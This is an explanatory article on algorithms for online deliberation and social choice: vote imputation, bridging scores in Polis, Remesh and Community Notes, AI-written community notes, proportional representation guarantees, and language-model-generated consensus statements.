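where wᵢⱼ is the entry for person i and item j, and N is the number of people. It then takes the action whose item has the higher total.

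Now a new participant, whose entries are both zero, clicks "agree" on item 1. The software changes the entry for item 1 to c. The total for item 1 rises by c and the total for item 2 stays the same, so action 1 becomes more likely if c is positive. If the participant instead chooses item 1 over item 2 in a direct comparison, the software adds b to the entry for item 1 and subtracts b from the entry for item 2. This shifts the gap between the totals by 2b in favour of item 1, so b must also be positive for the choice to make action 1 more likely.

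The algebraic conditions are easy to meet, but it is harder to meet the condition that at least one system must use the totals to decide what to do. By this standard, a consultation has not measured anyone's will if the government ignores the results, however carefully people voted.

The argument also depends on the agent adding up the votes. If the agent instead scores each item by its approval in the least favourable group, an extra vote from a more favourable group does not change the score, and telling that voter that a click makes the item more likely would be misleading. A consultation using such a rule would need to explain it to participants before they vote.

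None of these conditions requires voters to be informed, so a will matrix could satisfy them all and still contain uninformed opinion. In his own statement at the end of the paper, co-author Aviv Ovadya similarly worries that readers will think such a signal is sufficient even if it comes mainly from polling, without the context that deliberation provides.

### Filling in the missing votes

Even a small matrix has large gaps. Suppose every participant writes one statement and votes on 20. Then 100 participants would fill in 20% of the matrix, but 10,000 would fill in only 0.2%. The share falls because doubling the number of participants doubles the votes cast but quadruples the possible votes.

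In this example, averaging only the votes that people cast is too imprecise for any rule that compares support between groups. Each statement receives about 20 votes however many people take part. If half the participants agree with a statement, the estimate of its support will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. A group that makes up a fifth of the participants will cast only about four of those votes, so the typical error within that group is 25 points.

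Remesh therefore predicts the missing votes, which is a smaller task than predicting the views of someone who never took part. It relies partly on latent factors, which are numbers that software calculates from patterns in people's answers. Nobody decides beforehand what these numbers mean. The idea dates back to at least the late 1970s, when Jean-François Steiner asked people to rate a few hundred words by how much they liked them. Revel and Pénigaud report that one resulting factor seemed to separate duty from pleasure.

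Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add fact-checks to posts, uses a simple version of such a model:

predicted vote = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s.

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, i_p is how readily this person agrees with statements, and i_s is how widely this statement appeals. The factors f_p and f_s show which way the person and the statement lean, so their product is positive when they lean the same way. The software picks the values that best fit the votes people have cast, then uses those values to predict the missing votes.

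A model like this has little data on a new statement with few votes. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) adds a language model that turns each statement into a text embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system can then use votes on one statement to predict votes on a related one, even in another language. The paper also identifies ways of collecting votes in which the number needed from each person stayed constant as the numbers of people and statements grew. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) describes the same combination of embeddings and latent factors, and reports that Remesh chooses its representative statements only after filling in the matrix.

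Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75 to 80% for these predictions. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often participants agree with the statements they see. If they agree with 70% of them, a program that always predicts "agree" will be right 70% of the time.

The distribution of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose the system misclassifies 20% of both agreements and disagreements. A statement with 60% support will appear to have 56%, and one with 30% support will appear to have 38%. The gap shrinks, but the more popular statement stays ahead. The order can change if errors are more common for some groups or statements than for others.

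A small example shows how little it takes. Five people from two regions vote on three statements about AI agents, and one vote is missing:

| Person | A: Agents must keep a record of every payment | B: Agents may make small payments without asking | C: Agents may pay if they ask each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| North 2 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| North 3 | Agree | ? | Disagree |
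| South 1 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| South 2 | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

Each statement's score is its approval in the region that likes it less, and the statement with the highest score wins. Everyone in the North agrees with A, but only half of the South does, so A scores 50%. Nobody in the South agrees with C, so C scores zero. Everyone in the South agrees with B, so B's score is its approval in the North.

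We can predict North 3's missing vote on B by giving B a factor of +1 and C a factor of −1, since everyone who voted on both took opposite sides. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the other terms in the formula and count "agree" as +1 and "disagree" as −1. North 3 disagreed with C, so f_p × (−1) = −1, and this person's factor f_p is +1. The predicted vote on B is then (+1) × (+1) = +1, or "agree".

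| Treatment of the missing vote | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted: agree | 50% | 67% | B |
| Left blank | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| Actual vote: disagree | 50% | 33% | A |

The last row is plausible. North 3 may have rejected C because they think agents should never make payments, in which case they would reject B too. The voting pattern doesn't show this, and a text embedding might not either, because B and C look like opposites. A written reason would have shown whether North 3 objects to all payments.

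To find such mistakes, Konya, Turan and colleagues suggest that organisers hide some of the votes people have cast and check how well the model predicts them. They also suggest showing participants the votes predicted on their behalf, which would let North 3 correct the error. Another of their proposals is to ask each person about the statements where an answer would most reduce the uncertainty, instead of a random selection.

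The peacebuilders' organisers worried that a wrong prediction about one small group could eliminate a statement that both sides would have accepted, so they used two methods to choose promising statements and kept any that passed either one. A language model then condensed these into a short list. After the joint review, every participant voted on every statement, so no votes had to be predicted. This final vote meant that participants did not have to endorse something they disliked, but it could not restore a statement that both methods had wrongly rejected.

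## How do algorithms find statements that opposing groups accept?

The peacebuilders' organisers had to pick a few promising statements from everything participants had written. Counting votes would have favoured whichever side sent more people, so the organisers used bridging, which ranks statements by their support across groups that usually disagree. Polis and Community Notes both use versions of this idea, but they find the groups and score statements differently.

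### From votes to groups

Polis dates from 2012, and governments from Finland to Taiwan have used it for consultations. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021), the software turns votes into groups as follows:

1. An organiser describes the topic and writes some opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can submit short statements of their own, which moderators may reject, but they cannot reply to anyone.
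3. The software records the votes as +1, −1 and 0. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out people with fewer than seven votes.
4. Principal component analysis, a standard method of dimension reduction, replaces each person's long row of votes with two coordinates that preserve as much of the variation as two numbers can. On the resulting map, people who vote alike tend to be close together.
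5. A clustering method called k-means divides the map into groups of neighbours. The software tries two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated ones.

The software fills in missing votes with averages, so someone who has voted on only 25 of 100 statements would land near the centre of the map. To correct for this, the software multiplies their distance from the centre by √(100/25), which doubles it. It does not process the text of the statements, so the groups depend only on the votes.

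Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber was part of vTaiwan, a process for turning public discussion into law. Close to 2,000 people took part and submitted nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained. The remaining participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it, but both groups supported liability insurance for drivers, and nearly everyone saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve taxis. The map's two coordinates captured only about 28% of the variation in the votes, so people close together on the map could still disagree about a lot.

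### Scoring a statement

Polis looks for such points of agreement with a score called group-informed consensus. For each group it calculates

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added numbers stop a handful of votes from counting for too much. A group with one vote, in favour, gets 2/3 instead of 100%, and a group that has not voted gets 1/2. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

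Suppose a group of 198 people and a group of 48 all vote on two statements. Statement X scores 160/200 × 40/50 = 0.64, and statement Y scores 198/200 × 15/50 = 0.30.

| Statement | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Total support | Group-informed consensus | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 159 of 198 | 39 of 48 | 80% | 0.64 | 80% |
| Y | 197 of 198 | 14 of 48 | 86% | 0.30 | 29% |

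Y wins a plain count because the large group's strong support outweighs the small group's objections, but X wins on group-informed consensus. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, says the score is meant to let even one small group stop a statement if its members are united against it.

The last column shows max-min agreement, the score used on Remesh, which is a statement's support in the group that likes it least. It also favours X, but it can rank statements differently from the product. A statement with 95% support in one group and 55% in the other has a product of 0.52, compared with 0.49 for a statement with 70% in both. Max-min agreement ranks the second statement higher, because its lowest support is 70% rather than 55%. Organisers can also use max-min agreement as a threshold. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues,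 2024) kept a proposed aim for AI behaviour only if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% max-min agreement.

Hafid and colleagues compared max-min with a plain count, which chooses the most popular statements, on Remesh dialogues about the right to protest. On the divisive questions, the plain count left about as many people as random choice did, or more, without any statement they agreed with. Max-min consistently did better than the plain count.

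### Community Notes

Community Notes began in January 2021, and at first a majority of raters decided whether a note was helpful. X, then called Twitter, replaced this rule with bridging in March 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that polarisation fell after the change.

The software scores a note without sorting raters into groups. It fits the same model that predicts missing votes, μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s, and uses the note's intercept, i_s, as the score. The product f_p · f_s accounts for support from raters who lean the same way as the note, so i_s is roughly the note's appeal to someone who leans neither way.

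Suppose X and Y are notes, everyone in the large group has a factor of +1, and everyone in the small group has a factor of −1, ignoring μ and i_p. Y has 99% support in the large group and 29% in the small one, so the model gives it an intercept of 0.64 and a note factor of 0.35 (0.64 + 0.35 = 0.99 and 0.64 − 0.35 = 0.29). X has nearly the same support in both groups, so its factor is close to zero and its intercept is 0.81. X again ranks above Y because its intercept is higher, and the sizes of the groups don't affect the result.

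The real software also pulls every intercept towards zero, to avoid reading too much into a few ratings. In a version with only the intercept, the score would be

i_s = n × (average rating) / (n + λ),

where n is the number of ratings and λ sets the strength of the pull. If λ is 5, a note that everyone finds helpful scores 0.5 after five ratings and 0.9 after 45. A good note can therefore fail because too few people have seen it.

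This form of bridging runs continuously, since a note's score can change as ratings arrive. Raters see the note and its sources, which is more than an ordinary poll provides, but they don't deliberate, and nobody asks them to listen to the other side before they rate. Broad acceptance also doesn't guarantee that a note is true, although a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines found that 97% of those it examined were entirely accurate.

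### Late notes and AI writers

Notes often arrive too late. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined 30,000 notes on health and found a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note. Reaching a verdict from the ratings took another 7.2 hours, and 87.9% of the notes never received one. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) covered a wider range of topics and found that the notes that reached Helpful status, which makes them public, did so a median of 6.2 hours and an average of 21.7 hours after they were written. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the share of notes that reached Helpful status had been falling since May 2024.

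These delays matter because posts spread fastest at the start. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a study of 237,180 noted posts and their reposts, which found that notes reduce a post's spread once they appear but often come too late for its most viral stage. The computation also takes time. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) ran only the first phase of the official code on the complete rating history, which kept the running time under 24 hours.

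Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested this arrangement, in which people and models both write notes but only people rate them. The most recent figures come from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the largest of these programs, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status but used only 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. The daily number of Helpful notes from all writers rose by 86% in roughly a year.

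The Community Writer searches for text that will pass the bridging test. It drafts several notes, using models that include one trained on Community Notes data, and picks the drafts that another model predicts raters will accept. It then monitors the ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. This saves raters time, but it also means that much of what readers see comes from a system tuned for raters' approval.

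An independent test suggests that AI can write good notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the margin was smallest on the right. Yet only 13% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better.

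AI has sped up the writing, but a note still needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer. Faster writing cannot solve this, and it may make the problem worse if it produces more notes than people are willing to rate. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a first-hand account of running an AI writer during the 2026 election campaign, warns that raters may not publish even an accurate, neutrally worded note.

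### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues used bridging in a much harder setting with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. About 100 people took part in three separate dialogues. The first was for Israeli Jews, because the organisers thought the more powerful side should bear the burden of taking part without any encouraging results from the others. The second was for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and the third was for Palestinian citizens of Israel.

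Participants in each dialogue were asked what they would not accept from the other side and what they would not do themselves. Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza gave surprisingly compatible answers. For example, these Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and the Israelis had independently ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared such results with all sides to build trust before the joint dialogue.

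About 120 people then took part in the joint dialogue, in Hebrew, Arabic and English. To choose promising statements, the organisers used a max-min threshold alongside the Community Notes model. The Alliance put the five demands to world leaders into a joint letter for its advocacy work. The participants also agreed on five messages to people in the region:

| Message | Lowest agreement on any side | Rank by importance |
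|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

The ranking comes from a runoff that repeatedly removes the message with the fewest first choices, giving each side equal weight whatever its numbers.

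It is impressive that peacebuilders on all sides of a war could endorse a call to end the occupation. They had chosen to take part, however, and Konya and colleagues stress that the results do not describe Israeli or Palestinian opinion in general. The study also did not compare its method with a plain count. Among people already looking for common ground, a simpler method might have found many of the same statements.

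### Redrawing the groups

A statement's bridging score depends on how people are divided into groups. Suppose statement P has 90% support in group A and 50% in group B, while statement Q has 60% and 70%. Polis multiplies the groups' levels of support, so P scores 0.45 and Q scores 0.42, ignoring the small corrections. If the software splits B into two groups that vote the same way on both statements, B's support is counted twice, and Q wins by 0.29 to 0.23 although nobody has changed their vote. Max-min would choose Q in both cases, but its choice can also change if the new groups differ in their views.

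Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations. In most of them, the software had reported exactly two groups. The software starts each calculation from the previous result, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations, and most of the mismatches had more groups than reported. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better, but when an organiser announces that "the public falls into two camps", that division may be partly a product of the software. The method also cannot choose a single group, even if everyone broadly agrees.

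The technique itself also has weaknesses. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that clustering can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Grossi suggests "fair clustering" methods, which try to represent each person's attitudes properly.

Remesh avoids these problems by using groups that the organisers define, such as political parties or age bands. But then the organisers have to know which divisions matter, and participants have to disclose sensitive information accurately. Community Notes learns its main division from the ratings, and that division closely follows the left–right divide. The model might treat a note as bridging if it appeals to city-dwellers of both parties, even if everyone in the countryside dislikes it.

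Gelauff recommends that organisers redo the analysis after a conversation closes. They could try several reasonable groupings and report which statements do well under all of them. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues go further in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), seeking guarantees for every possible coalition, including those nobody defined in advance.

### Agreement on bland statements

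Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging may favour vague statements, because it is easier to agree that peace is good than to agree on a border. In their table of messages, the call to end occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest agreement, so max-min alone would have put it last, but participants ranked it second in importance.

The Uber consultation shows a similar pattern. Opponents of Uber disagreed that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi services could improve. Supporters and opponents both wanted fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. They also agreed on liability insurance, which is a concrete demand, so bridging can produce specific proposals as well as vague ones.

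Polis may add to the problem through the way it chooses which statement to show next. The chance that a participant sees a statement is proportional to

[a · (1 − p) · (1 + E) · (1 + 8 · 2^(−N/5))]²,

where a and p are the estimated shares who agree and pass, E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and N is the number of votes so far. The last term helps new statements get their first votes. But the formula also rewards agreement. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to appear as one everyone disagreed with, if E is the same. An unpopular statement may therefore never reach the people who would have supported it.

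In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. The formula may be the cause, or people may prefer to write things that others will accept. A software bug switched off the weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from before and during that period to test whether the formula is responsible.

Konya and colleagues propose measuring how concrete each statement is and combining this with the bridging score. Organisers can also ask participants to rank the final statements by importance, as the peacebuilders did, or ask narrower questions once the broad points are settled. None of these methods will create agreement where people disagree, so a useful report would also list the important statements that failed and the groups that rejected them.

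The votes, like the statements, may be shallow. In the conversations Gelauff studied, the median participant's first session lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants came back for another. Polis can show where opposing groups agree, but unless organisers combine it with a briefing and discussion, it mostly shows agreement between raw opinions.

### Faking a bridge

Small groups are the easiest targets for fake participants. On Polis, attackers don't have to claim membership of a group, because the software will place them in it if they vote as its members do on other statements.

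In the example of X and Y, suppose that supporters of Y infiltrate the group of 48 in this way and the groups otherwise stay the same. If the infiltrators agree with Y and disagree with X, 18 of them, or 7% of all participants, are enough to put Y ahead on group-informed consensus. If they agree with Y but don't vote on X, it takes 50. Max-min is somewhat harder to manipulate in this example, since it takes 26 infiltrators who vote on both statements.

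Polis recognises participants through browser cookies, so someone who deletes the cookie can return and vote as a new person. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations over concerns about vote integrity. The small number is reassuring, but a careful attack would be hard to spot in the anonymous data that organisers publish.

On Community Notes, an attacker first has to build a history of ratings that looks like the other side's. This takes longer, but a patient organisation could do it. According to *Community Notes* (2025), new members must also earn the right to write notes by rating others' notes well. This slows down coordinated writers more than coordinated raters, who can start rating once X admits them. The threat is real, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to its investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation on the system.

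X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can search for accounts that act together. Choosing participants by lot is a stronger defence, but organisers would lose the openness that let Aufstehen, a German political movement, attract more than 33,000 people to a Polis conversation in 2018. About a quarter of the votes in that conversation arrived on the first day.

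## How can minorities be guaranteed a share of the result?

Bridging scores protect a minority only if the organisers or the software have recognised it as a group. Some rules from voting theory protect any large enough set of people who agree on something, even if nobody has noticed them. The protection a minority needs depends on whether the result is a list of statements or a single statement.

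*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) illustrates the difference with a buffet and a set of binding guidelines. At a buffet, every guest should find something they like, and they can ignore the rest. But if a university department adopts ten guidelines for supervising doctoral students, everyone has to follow all ten, so it may matter more that no group strongly objects to a large share of them. A list showing the range of public opinion is like the buffet, while a single statement used to instruct an AI system is more like the guidelines, because people who dislike it can't pick another.

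### A list that represents everyone

Suppose 100 people vote on statements for a report that has room for five. Sixty approve a1, a2, a3, a4 and a5, 20 approve only b, and 20 approve only c. If the report includes the five most approved statements, a1 to a5, it will contain nothing that the other 40 people approve.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a guarantee that rules this out, called justified representation. With n people and k places on the list, if a group of at least n/k people all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve something on the list. In the example, n/k is 20, so the list has to include b and c, which leaves three places for the statements that the other 60 people like.

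A list like this always exists, although several well-known voting rules can fail to find it. One way to find it is to add the statement that the most people approve, set those people aside, and repeat with the people who remain. To see why this works, suppose that after five rounds 20 people remained who all approved the same statement. Each statement added must then have had at least 20 supporters among the people remaining at the time, or the statement those 20 approved would have been added instead. But then the five rounds would have set aside all 100 people, so nobody could remain.

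A group of 19 falls just below the threshold, so it is guaranteed nothing. A list of ten statements would lower the threshold to ten people, but fewer readers would finish it.

Justified representation also puts few limits on the rest of the list. Suppose the supporters of b also approve b2, and the supporters of c also approve c2. The list a1, b, b2, c, c2 meets the guarantee, but it gives 60% of the people only one of the five places. This problem arises in practice too. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applied justified representation to online comments, and Hafid and colleagues report that one or two comments were typically enough to satisfy it when there were eight places to fill.

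*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines balanced justified representation. A list meets this standard if every person can be matched with one statement on it, 20 people to each in this example, without leaving a justified complaint. A complaint is justified if at least 20 people approve the same statement but none of them approves the statement they were matched with. On the list above, only 20 of a1's 60 supporters can be matched with it. The other 40 all approve a2 but must be matched with statements they don't approve, so the list fails. A balanced list has b, c and three of the statements from a1 to a5.

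Another way to strengthen justified representation is to require that the list be in the core, meaning that no group could use its own share of the places to give every member more statements they approve. The 60 people are entitled to three of the five places and could fill them with a1, a2 and a3. Each of them would then have three statements they approve instead of one, so the unbalanced list is not in the core. For years nobody knew whether a list in the core always exists. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that it does and gave an efficient algorithm for finding one. GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session with them.

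The core counts how many statements on the list a person approves, which makes sense if each statement is a separate point. Fish and colleagues treat each statement as a complete viewpoint, and think people have a claim to one that captures their position well. They argue that adding up each person's partial agreement across the list instead would fill the list with vague, inoffensive statements.

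### Generative social choice

These guarantees only compare the list with statements that somebody has already written. Twenty people might share a view that none of them has put into words the others would approve. Fish and colleagues extend balanced representation to every statement anyone could write, by asking a language model two kinds of question:

- A discriminative query asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
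- A generative query supplies a group of people and a number r, and asks for the statement that the r-th most satisfied member would rate as highly as possible.

A low r allows a statement that suits a few people very well, while a high r calls for something with wider appeal. For 100 people and five places, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Ask for a statement that maximises the 20th-highest rating among the remaining people.
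2. Predict how each remaining person would rate it.
3. Match it with the 20 who would rate it highest, and remove them.
4. Repeat until the list has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the list has balanced justified representation if the model answers every query perfectly. Suppose the list lacked it. Then some 20 people would all give a missing statement at least a 6, say, but rate their own matches below 6. Just before the first of them left, all 20 were available, so the model could have written the missing statement. Whatever it wrote instead must have earned at least a 6 from 20 people. The person who left was among the 20 who liked that statement most, so they must have given it at least a 6, which contradicts the assumption that they rated their match below 6.

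In tests, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o was bad at finding groups of like-minded people, so a clustering program found them and GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each group.

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 US residents, who took a median of 26 minutes to explain their views in writing and rate example statements. The algorithm produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view. The researchers matched 20 people with each statement to maximise the average rating. For comparison,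 they used a single prompt to give GPT-4o all the written answers and ask for five statements.

| | Algorithm | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of own match (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The algorithm's list did slightly better on every measure. GPT-4o's training data must contain a lot of argument about abortion, so the difference might be larger on a less familiar topic. A list would have broken the guarantee if 20 people had shared a complaint about it, and both lists passed this check. However, the researchers could only test each list against the statements on the other one, and an untested statement might have united a larger group.

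The participants also received no briefing and heard no opposing arguments, so the list was a careful summary of raw opinion. Organisers could instead use the method after a deliberation.

### When the model is wrong or the group is large

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out how much of the guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes. If no predicted rating is off by more than one point, and the model's statements always attract at least 80% of the best possible statement's support, a modified algorithm protects groups of 25 people instead of 20. It protects them only against falling short by more than two points. The result depends on the largest error, so knowing that the average error in the abortion study was 0.93 is not enough to apply it.

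Boehmer and colleagues also limited the number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list with one short statement for each looks like an even split. Under their version, the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the words. They tested their system on comments from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. For their system, 5% of the sampled alternative statements exposed a violation of the guarantee, compared with 13% to 37% for four simpler methods. But these results rely on GPT-4o's estimates of what the residents would think of the lists, not on the residents' own answers.

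*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that language models are weak at predicting people's views of new statements on contested topics, where the method would be most useful. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on the generated list alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the list only if none of those statements exposed a violation. This takes another round of voting, but the guarantee would then rest partly on real votes.

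A large population creates a different difficulty, because a generative query has to describe everyone in the group to the model. Showing the model a few people at a time can fail, because it may return a statement that suits those few perfectly instead of one that many more people would have liked. In the 100-person example, queries that each cover only 16 people cannot guarantee even ordinary justified representation, however many queries the organisers run.

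The proof of this relies on contrived cases in which every small group has a favourite statement that nobody else likes. If opinions have more structure, a random sample of people is enough for each generative query. The sample's size does not depend on the size of the population, so the prompt for a whole country does not need to be longer than the prompt for a city. The algorithm still has to predict everyone's rating of each new statement, and *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the generative queries take many calls to a model.

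### Testing the rules on real votes

Hafid and colleagues used Remesh's dialogues about protest to compare max-min with a plain count and to test rules based on justified representation. The data covered six questions, with between 105 and 307 participants each. Two questions counted as controversial because five randomly chosen statements left more than 20% of participants with none they agreed with.

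| Rule | What it looks for | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Most approvals | Needs only a tally | Represents people no better than random choice |
| Max-min | Support in every political group | Finds the most widely acceptable statements | Needs to know people's politics |
| Diversity | Statements with different supporters | Covers the widest range, with little repetition | Can ignore a large group |
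| Justified and balanced representation | A statement for each large group | Leaves few people out of very short lists | Can include near-duplicates |
| DiverseBJR | Balance without near-duplicates | Best compromise for two or three statements | May not always be achievable |

Hafid and colleagues propose a new rule, DiverseBJR, which treats two statements as near-duplicates if similar sets of people approve them. When several statements would serve equally well, it picks the one with the fewest near-duplicates. Then, when filling spare places, it avoids near-duplicates of statements it has already chosen, as long as a quick check shows that the list can still be balanced.

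For example, suppose three people are choosing two statements. Persons 1 and 2 approve the first, persons 2 and 3 approve the second, and only person 3 approves the third. A balanced rule might choose the first and second, but DiverseBJR chooses the first and third because their supporters don't overlap. Everyone still approves one of the chosen statements, and the list covers a wider range of views, but it includes a statement with one supporter instead of one with two.

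On the protest data, DiverseBJR usually left the fewest people unrepresented when the list had two or three statements. On longer lists, selecting only for diversity sometimes did better than ordinary or balanced representation. The rules based on representation were about as good as a plain count at including a statement that every political group could accept, so protecting minorities did not reduce common ground. Max-min was better than both at including such a statement, as expected.

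This is useful evidence for anyone who has to summarise a consultation in a few lines. However, only two of the questions were controversial, and Remesh had predicted many of the votes. The results were similar on complete votes from a British citizens' assembly, although each group there had only five people and five statements. Nobody has yet tested whether participants in a live deliberation would find the new lists fairer.

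### A statement that no group can block

A list can include both sides of a disagreement, but an AI agent can't both ask before every payment and never ask. When only one option can be chosen, a minority needs some power to block the options it finds worst.

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving each group blocking power in proportion to its size. Take n people who have ranked m statements. A coalition T blocks a statement if there is a set S of other statements that every member of T prefers to it, and

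|S| / m > 1 − |T| / n.

The proportional veto core is the set of statements that no coalition can block. With ten statements, the condition works out like this:

| Share of people in the coalition | Other statements they must all prefer |
|---|---|
| 10% | Cannot block anything |
| 20% | 9 |
| 30% | 8 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 100% | 1 |

A coalition of 30% can therefore block a statement only if all its members prefer the same eight other statements to it. Members of a smaller coalition must dislike a statement more, relative to the alternatives, to block it.

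Suppose 60 out of 100 people rank X first and Y second, while the other 40 rank Y first and X last. X would win a majority vote between the two. But the 40 prefer all nine other statements to X and need only seven to block it. Nobody can block Y, because the 60 prefer only X to it and would need five such statements. The core therefore excludes X and allows Y, which is everyone's first or second choice.

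It is debatable whether a minority should have this much power. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules between Moulin's and one that favours majorities, with a single setting that controls the balance. A public body would have to justify its choice of setting as it would any other voting rule.

Many joint statements also contain several points. Aziz, Guo and Lederer extend the veto core to such cases by limiting how many disliked points a group has to accept. Suppose a committee is choosing two rules out of five, and more than half of its members prefer both y1 and y2 to both x1 and x2. The committee may then adopt x1 or x2, but not both. Some set of rules always satisfies every such limit, but checking whether a given set does can take impractically long when there are many people and many rules.

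### Searching an unlimited supply of statements

A language model can write any number of statements, so there may be no fixed set of ten to count. Chooi and colleagues therefore weight statements by how likely they are to come up. A coalition now needs to prefer a set that makes up more than

1 − |T| / n + ε

of what the model would produce. The margin ε makes blocking slightly harder, which allows for the errors that come with sampling. Every statement has a critical ε, the smallest margin at which nobody can block it. A value near zero means that the statement is good common ground.

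Their algorithm is simple:

1. Have the model write a large batch of statements.
2. Pick a person at random and ask which remaining statement they like least.
3. Delete that statement.
4. Repeat the last two steps until one statement is left.

No coalition of participants can block the surviving statement. Each member deleted a statement they liked less than the survivor, so none of those deleted statements can be among the ones that all members prefer to the survivor. This always leaves too few preferred statements for the coalition to block the survivor.

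The batch of statements must also be typical of the model's output, and the people must be typical of the public. The error in a random sample is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Whatever the size of the population, keeping the error below ε therefore takes a number of statements and people proportional to 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor.

No algorithm can do much better in every case. Suppose a model produces only two statements, and half of the public prefers each. If one comes up slightly more often, its supporters can block the other. Finding out which is more common is like finding out which way a coin is biased, and halving the bias quadruples the number of tosses needed. The same problem arises if the statements are equally common but slightly more people prefer one. A batch of roughly 1/ε statements will probably contain an acceptable one, and the rest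 of the work is identifying it.

Under the proven formula, a margin of 0.1 with 95% certainty requires about 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to pick their least favourite from all of them. People can make this choice by comparing two statements at a time, which is easier but requires far more questions.

In experiments, much smaller samples were enough. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play 100 people with varied backgrounds, write a statement for each, and rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. They then gave the voting rules only 20 people's rankings of 20 statements. On abortion, a veto rule that picks from the core of the sample had an average critical ε of 0.0008, where lower is better. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, scored 0.0075, and the Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses, scored 0.0108. Choosing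 the statement with the most first places scored 0.0865, worse than choosing at random.

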